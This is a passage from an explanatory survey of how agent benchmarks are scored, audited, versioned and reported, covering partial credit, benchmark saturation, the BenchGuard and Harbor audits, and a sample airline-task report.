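| 12.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6.25 | 1 | 3 (4 without the cap) |

The cap prevents one task from dominating the average. If an expert made a program only 1.001 times as fast, an agent that made it twice as fast would score about 693 without a cap. Dong and colleagues also exclude tasks where the reference barely improves on the baseline. The value of 3 is a convention, but on ALE-Bench the tiers stayed the same with any cap of 2 or more, or with no cap.

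The derivation depends on its conditions, and a user might disagree that equal ratios are equally valuable, since going from 100 seconds to 50 saves twice as much time as going from 50 to 25. An average can also hide failures, because an agent that scores 2 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest has the same mean as one that matches the reference every time. Dong and colleagues therefore report the share of valid runs first, then the average score.

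### Where partial credit fails

The table shows how many tiers the top ten models form on five benchmarks under different scoring rules. More tiers mean a finer ranking. SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune test whether agents can make programs run faster. Only seven models have results on SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Official score | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit above it too |
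|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | 3 | not available |

Giving credit for results above the reference helps most when many runs exceed it, as on ALE-Bench but not on METR's tasks, where few do. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring already separated the top agents well. Graded credit made the ranking less clear because the competitions' measures have heavy tails, so a few extreme results can outweigh the rest.

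Averaging can also undo the benefit of a continuous score. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) chose such a score for *SWE-fficiency* because they expected pass rates to bunch near 0% at first and near 100% later. They divide the agent's speedup by the expert's and take the harmonic mean over tasks, which weights low values heavily. Suppose an agent matches the expert on nine tasks but fails a tenth, where the expert made the program 100 times faster. The agent scores 1 on each of the nine tasks and 0.01 on the tenth. Its ordinary average is about 0.90, but its harmonic mean is 10 / (9 + 100), or about 0.09. A few failures can therefore hide differences on the other tasks. The official score put all seven models in one tier, while a simple pass mark separated them into four.

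Many tasks have nothing to measure beyond success. A tau-bench agent, for example, either makes the right booking or does not. Dong and colleagues sampled 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench, and found none with a measured quantity. Because the samples were small, as many as 10–15% of the tasks on each benchmark could still have one.

Developers can give partial credit on such tasks for completing some steps. *OSWorld 2.0* does this with checkpoints and, according to *AgentTime* (2026), counts a task as complete only if the agent meets every one. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes similar schemes for web tasks, including one whose checkpoint scores matched people's judgements more closely than an overall judgement of the transcript did. Checkpoints are most informative on long tasks that agents usually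 fail. They cannot distinguish between agents that complete every task. Partial credit may also reward work that has no value to a customer, such as a booking that is 80% finished.

### Harder tasks and benchmark turnover

The usual response to saturation is a harder benchmark. Dong and colleagues tested one way to make a benchmark harder by raising the pass mark on ALE-Bench. They split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

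With the pass mark set at the median human's level, the top ten later models tied. Raising it to the contest winner's level split them into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models then scored zero on every problem. A mark chosen to separate the earlier models left the later top ten tied again. The log-ratio score split the earlier top ten into two tiers and the later top ten into three. A single pass mark separates only agents near that level, so raising it loses information about weaker agents.

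The experiment changed the pass mark without adding any tasks, so it does not rule out a need for harder benchmarks. It also relies on one benchmark, and the researchers had to estimate many of the release dates. New tasks reduce contamination and can test abilities that the old ones missed. They are also the only way to make a benchmark harder if each task has one correct ending.

New tasks separate agents best if they expose real differences in ability. Liu and colleagues calculate that about 900 tasks could separate two agents if their results differ on 11% of the tasks and one agent does better on 60% of those. A developer can look for kinds of work that might reveal differences in ability, but choosing individual tasks because a particular agent wins them would decide the comparison in advance.

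Harder tasks take longer to run, so benchmarks made of them tend to be small. Wang notes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that a pass/fail test returns a single bit of information after a lot of work. Wang argues that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, each task will probably have to yield more information, which graded credit can provide where partial progress can be measured.

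Replacing benchmarks also makes progress harder to follow. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. The cards covered flagship models that seven companies released between 2024 and 2026. Only a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with results for the same company's previous flagship, meaning that they used the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and harness. The last flagship card to report SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026.

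Saturation is only one reason for this turnover. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and faulty tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) adds that developers may leave out a score to save money or to present a model more favorably. A missing result is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has stopped working.

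A new version of a benchmark can keep some continuity with old scores. Dong and colleagues propose fixing a dated baseline and reference for each task so that old and new versions can share a scale. They divided ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder, newer half, and re-ran three agents to link them. Linking the halves this way was almost as accurate as re-running every old model, with a difference of one to three points.

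## Practices for building and reporting a benchmark

Developers can link an old version of a benchmark to a new one only if they recorded suitable baselines when they built the old one. Most other remedies also depend on early decisions. For example, developers can't judge whether a task belongs in the test until they have decided what a score should show.

### From the claim to retirement

The table puts the remedies in the order in which a developer needs them.

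| Step | What the developer does | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Name the ability, the setting and the decision the score should inform | Tasks that do not represent the ability |
| Write tasks | Have experts write original tasks based on their own work | Memorized answers and unrealistic work |
| Solve the tasks | Run a reference solution in the finished environment | Impossible tasks |
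| Try to pass without the ability | Run a do-nothing agent and some shortcut scripts | Passes that require no skill |
| Pilot the graders | Compare their verdicts with people's on varied right and wrong solutions | False rejections and acceptances |
| Set budgets and trials | Fix the limits, the number of trials and the treatment of crashes in advance | Differences due to spending or luck |
| Hold tasks back | Keep some tasks from agent developers | Overfitting |
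| Publish | Release scores with intervals, costs, versions and transcripts | Results nobody can check |
| Audit | Have outsiders review tasks, successes and failures | Faults the creators overlook |
| Version | Give each change to the tasks or grader a new number | Comparisons between different tests |
| Retire | Stop using the score once it no longer supports the claim | Decisions based on chance or memorization |

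*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), a guide from the AI platform Hugging Face, uses the example of a physics laboratory that wants an agent to analyze graphene. The agent has to fit curves to the peaks of a Raman spectrum, a record of how a sample scatters laser light, and report a ratio that indicates defects. According to a Korean summary of the guide, PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), Ghosh and colleagues tested the evaluation before trusting any model's score. A script that read off the height of each peak, without fitting any curves, got the right ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so they added a check on the fitted values.

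Running a do-nothing agent would not have revealed this fault, because such an agent never reports a ratio. Developers therefore also need to test the benchmark with shortcuts that produce plausible answers.

According to the transcripts, 11 of the 13 failures by the model gpt-oss-120b left no results file, and only two had bad fits. An engineer who saw only the score might have tried to improve the model's physics, when its main problem was failing to deliver a file. The example is too small to rank models, with eight artificial spectra and three trials of each, but it shows how to check a test.

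For graders that use rubrics, *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends pilots with human judges and *control submissions*, which are finished pieces of work put through the grader to check its verdicts. It classifies rubric criteria along four axes, which are roughly what the judge examines (evaluation surface), how the judge checks it (verification mechanism), how the result becomes points (scoring semantics) and where the criterion came from (criterion origin).

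A pilot with too few controls can miss a grader's errors. If a grader accepts all 20 correct solutions in a pilot, its false rejection rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 5%, the grader must accept 59 correct solutions without rejecting any. The developer also needs a separate set of wrong solutions to test for false acceptances.

Budgets, such as time limits, also need a pilot test. PyTorchKR describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1, cited in the guide, in which moving an OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap shrank when agents had more time per task, so a developer who tried only one time limit could have mistaken slowness for a lack of ability.

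A benchmark that no longer separates the best agents doesn't always need to be retired. If its tasks produce a measurable quantity, *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* recommends giving graded credit instead of building a harder version. Changing the scoring doesn't help if the answers have leaked or the tasks no longer resemble the work the benchmark was originally claimed to measure.

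### Where the guides differ

The idea of managing a benchmark over its whole life predates most agent benchmarks. *BetterBench* (2024) divided that life into five stages and listed 46 criteria for assessing AI benchmarks in general, based on earlier literature and interviews. More recent guides deal with agents, and their advice differs partly because they are written for different readers.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for teams developing a product, recommends writing tests early, because two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the agent should handle unusual cases. Writing a test forces them to settle the question. The team behind Bolt AI, a tool for building apps, started writing tests only after its agent was in wide use, and took three months to build a system that combines code analysis, agents that try out the finished apps, and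 model judges.

Steunebrink is more concerned with measuring the best agents and recommends tasks in a "frontier difficulty band", which in practice means tasks that leading agents sometimes fail. A benchmark made only of such tasks would be a poor regression test for a product team and would provide little information about cheap models.

The guides also disagree about where tasks should come from. Steunebrink wants domain experts to write or specify tasks, each with real business or industrial value. Ghosh and colleagues advise developers to start from public tasks and existing software, and to spend the time they save on domain knowledge and validation. However, public tasks may be in models' training data, and a task written for one purpose may not suit another. Bean and colleagues ask developers who reuse datasets to acknowledge such limitations. The graphene example is a compromise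 that keeps the form of a public task but uses new spectra.

On reporting, Kapoor and colleagues put the most weight on controlling for cost. Steunebrink asks for both an average and diagnostic results that show where an agent fails. Ganhotra is most concerned with faults in the benchmark itself. The rule of no leaderboard without an audit trail requires the trail to accompany the score wherever someone quotes it and to state how much uncertainty remains. These demands are compatible, but a developer who met only one could still publish a misleading score, for example by reporting an agent's exact cost when grading errors caused half of its recorded failures.

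The hardest disagreement is over how much of a benchmark to keep secret. According to PyTorchKR, Artificial Analysis bases 60% of its latest Intelligence Index on private tests or tests with withheld answers. Ghosh and colleagues accept that developers may need to protect test questions, but object that keeping a test private doesn't guarantee it is good. They also cite a study which found that only one source had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so hardly anyone repeats a published test.

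Developers can decide separately whether to publish each part of an evaluation. They can keep the questions secret and still publish the harness, the grading method and the reasons for the task design. This would let outsiders find a faulty grading rule, though not a faulty question. Transcripts are harder to decide on because they usually contain the question and sometimes the answer.

Google DeepMind has piloted a technical alternative that Ghosh and colleagues call double-blind evaluation. The test runs inside a secure computing enclave, so the model's owner never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the model's parameters. This prevents leaks during the test, but someone independent still has to check that the questions are sound.

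### Automated audits

Benchmark creators have trouble finding faults in their own tasks. Tu and colleagues attribute this to *solution fixation*: people who have written a solution stop noticing the choices it contains and forget to mention them in the instructions. Their tool, BenchGuard, gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and prompts it to look for contradictions. The model rates each fault's severity and its own confidence, and cites the relevant lines so that an expert can check the finding. BenchGuard sorts faults into four categories with 14 subcategories.

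| Category | Subcategories | Typical faults |
|---|---:|---|
| Reference solution | 3 | Wrong logic, mishandled data, wrong output format |
| Grading | 5 | Conflict with the instructions, biased judge, missing checks, wrong tolerance, ignored randomness |
| Instructions | 3 | Missing requirements, contradictions, impossible requests |
| Environment | 3 | Missing software, wrong file paths, too little memory or time |

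One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis problems, asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. The grading script looks for the drug's ordinary name, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks without catching this mismatch.

The audit found 12 faults that the creators confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6 alone identified 10 of them from the task files, and 11 when it could also see programs that agents had written. But the list of 12 came from the audit, so these figures don't show how many faults BenchGuard missed.

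BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a fairer test of BenchGuard because experts working independently of the tool had revised 17 of the 50 tasks, correcting 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 exactly, while the best single model identified 13. The audit took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task.

The five models in the audit also reported 383 findings, including duplicates, and experts had to sort through many of them. Tu and colleagues reviewed 272 that did not match the experts' revisions and judged 24 to be strong signs of a real inconsistency. Merging duplicates left five. In one task, the reference solution discarded two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts had missed it. The review took under an hour, so for a benchmark of this size the expert's time may cost more than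 the models.

Neither SWE-bench nor tau-bench has had such a test. Tu and colleagues leave repository repair, web and computer use, and interactive tool use to future work, and BenchGuard's confidence ratings are not calibrated. BenchGuard's accuracy on customer conversation tasks is therefore unknown.

Audits of research papers suggest that automated checkers can make few mistakes and are improving quickly. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues compared papers with their code, then challenged every finding in a second pass. Eleven researchers judged 120 of the findings and considered 1.7% incorrect, or 10% counting trivial ones. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested models on economic policy papers. In July 2026, one model found 99% of errors in papers with a single error,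 while the best models 18 months earlier had found around 30%. BenchGuard's published results come from older models, so current ones might do better, but benchmark faults differ from errors in papers, so the improvement may not carry over.

A deeper worry is that models now help write, take and grade tests. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update evaluation materials and found that grading by language models is becoming more common. Wang asks whether this adds independent evidence or repeats the models' own blind spots. On BIXBench, the five models' blind spots differed enough that together they found seven more faults than the best model did alone. Still, all five missed an ambiguous definition and only partly identified several faults that depended on conventions in the field, so developers most need an expert for cases like these.

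### Shared infrastructure and expert labor

Much of the work in evaluating agents is connecting each agent to each benchmark. Connecting *n* agents to *m* benchmarks separately takes up to *m* × *n* pieces of software. If every agent and every benchmark connects to one common system, *m* + *n* are enough.

Harbor, an open-source harness first developed for Terminal-Bench, defines every task by its instructions, environment, tests and solution. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors adapted more than 80 benchmarks to this format, for use with 22 agents. Connecting each of 80 benchmarks directly to each of 22 agents would take 1,760 connections, while connecting them all to Harbor takes 102. A common format also makes other tools reusable. BenchGuard can read Harbor tasks, and the graphene example runs on Harbor.

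To check each conversion, contributors ran the same agent several times on the original benchmark and the Harbor version, and compared the scores. An automated reviewer, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer then examined the code. These checks missed some errors. Four tasks from the Harbor version of GAIA2, a test that simulates events on a user's phone and other apps, reached a later human review. No agent could pass any of the four, because the software never triggered the events that the grader required. A mistake like this in shared software can affect every laboratory that uses it.

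Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two scaffolds each on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times per task. The computing cost more than $300,000, or roughly a dollar per trial. Many of the benchmarks were redundant. The researchers chose 12, and every remaining benchmark ranked the agents much like one of those 12, with a rank correlation of at least 0.7. Three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark reproduced its overall ranking with an average correlation of 0.92.

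The models behind these correlations ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and almost any test can rank models that far apart correctly, so the correlations don't show that three tasks can rank the best agents. The result is more useful for deciding which benchmark to build next, since another of a familiar kind may add little information.

The team also selected a small set of hard tasks, *Harbor-Index*, and its selection process shows how much work sound tasks require:

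1. From the 6,627 tasks, it kept 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their trials.
2. A language model checked whether the tests matched the instructions and whether the difficulty was genuine, which left 307.
3. Fourteen human reviewers cut these to just over 110.
4. Three senior reviewers chose 100.
5. Reviewers studied transcripts, repaired faulty tasks and dropped those that stayed broken or became too easy, which left 82.

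Human reviewers found that about a third of the hardest candidates were broken. The frontier difficulty band carries this risk because a filter that keeps tasks strong agents fail also keeps tasks nobody can pass. The selection also partly explains the low scores on the finished set. GPT-5.5 with Codex leads with 28.0%, on tasks chosen because similar models had failed them. With only 82 tasks, a 95% interval around that score could extend almost 10 points in each direction.

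Shared computing can make benchmarks easier to run, even private ones. In *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) ran six open models on a private engineering benchmark from Google using only Hugging Face's servers. Expert labor is harder to share. The ICML keynote *From Scores to Process Evidence* proposes having experts first define the claim and the milestones, then using software to pick out the parts of long transcripts that they need to read. Grants can also pay for some of the work. In *The Art & Science of Benchmarking Agents*, Sala describes a $3 million program that funds open benchmarks. Shi and colleagues' single round of tests cost a tenth of that.

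### What developers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) measures how much of this information benchmark papers disclose. It scores the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA, and four older tests that need no agent, such as MMLU and HumanEval. In each of five fields, a paper receives 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

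| Field | What a reader needs to know | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Identity | Versions of the tasks and grader, and which tasks ran | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Setup | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or dollars | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
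| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers received any credit for reporting what it cost to run the agents, and none identified the exact environment. Several named a software package, but a package's owner can later give the same name to different contents. Reporting the package's *digest*, a code computed from its contents, would prevent this confusion.

A single auditor scored every paper once, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor might change two or three scores. This would hardly affect the results, since moving three of the agent benchmarks' 40 scores by half a point in the same direction would change their average by less than 0.04.

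The comparison with older tests is weaker. MBPP received full marks for cost because its paper reports the computing used for training, while SWE-bench received nothing although its paper also reports training time for one model. Giving MBPP a zero for cost would lower the older tests' average from 0.66 to 0.59. The auditor read only the abstracts and code repositories for OSWorld and MLE-bench, so the finding that no agent paper reports running costs is firm for only six of the eight papers. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced these benchmarks, and later leaderboards such as HAL do publish costs.

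Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and concluded that better software would help more than stricter peer review. They published code that adds about 30 lines to each of two existing programs and saves the settings, costs and failure counts after every run. According to NeurIPS slides on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, developers failed to acknowledge weaknesses in the design and implementation of 80% of the audited benchmarks.

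### A sample report

Suppose a benchmark has 200 airline service tasks and an agent attempts each one five times, for 1,000 trials, with a limit of $1 per trial. A full report could fit in one table.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Versions | Tasks 1.2, grader 1.2, scaffold 3.0, environment digest, dates of the run |
| Accuracy | 72.0% (95% interval 67.1% to 76.9%) |
| Accuracy by budget | 41% at $0.25, 63% at $0.50, 72% at $1.00 |
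| Cost per success | $0.60 |
| pass^5 | 50.0% |
| Graded fraction | 98.0%, with the other 20 trials counted as failures |
| Clean-subset accuracy | 75.0% (70.1% to 79.9%) on 180 tasks |
| Do-nothing agent | 4.0% on all tasks, 0% on the clean subset |
| Known faults | 12 tasks reject some valid solutions, and 8 accept inaction |
| Grader check on the clean subset | 1 of 50 recorded successes and 3 of 50 recorded failures were wrong |

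The agent succeeded in 720 of the 1,000 trials, five on each of 200 tasks. Trials of the same task tend to agree, so the evaluator has to calculate the confidence interval from the 200 task averages, which gives 4.9 points each way. Treating the trials as 1,000 independent results would give only 2.8 points.

Doubling the budget from $0.25 to $0.50 raised the score by 22 points, and doubling it again to the $1.00 limit raised it by nine, so a larger budget would probably help a little. The trials cost $432 in total and produced 720 successes, which is $0.60 per success.

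The agent solved 100 tasks in all five trials and another 84 in only some of them. An airline would want to know whether the two groups involve different kinds of requests.

The *graded fraction*, one of the checks proposed in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, bounds how much missing verdicts could change the measured accuracy. If all 20 ungraded trials were successes, accuracy would be 74%.

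Removing the 20 faulty tasks raises the agent's score by three points, to 75% (675 successes in 900 trials). The tasks that reject valid solutions had lowered the score, because the agent passed only 9 of 60 trials on them. The tasks that accept inaction had partly offset this, because it passed 36 of 40 trials on those.

The grader check suggests that the remaining mistakes cancel out. If 2% of recorded successes are wrong and 6% of recorded failures are really successes, the corrected score is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.06, which is again 75%. But with samples of 50, as many as 10% of recorded successes could be wrong, which alone would lower the score by almost eight points. This uncertainty is a reason to review more successes before the airline relies on the agent.

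### Whether more numbers help

A table like this may not help if nobody reads past the second row. Ganhotra describes an imaginary engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. This director might not have studied an audit trail. With more measures, a seller also has more chances to find one on which its agent comes first.

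Developers can limit that temptation by choosing the main measure when they state the claim, before they have any results, and they can still publish the other measures below it. For example, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi report an equally weighted average beside the five separate scores in their own audit, so readers who care most about cost can look at cost. They also suggest that leaderboards group entries that share a task version and setup, which would show readers which comparisons are valid without adding any numbers.

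One or two measures usually matter most for a particular decision. An airline might require a pass^5 of 80% on seat changes and a cost per success below $2. It would use the rest of the table to decide whether to believe those two figures. If the graded fraction were 51%, for instance, it would have good reason to set both figures aside until someone had graded the remaining trials.
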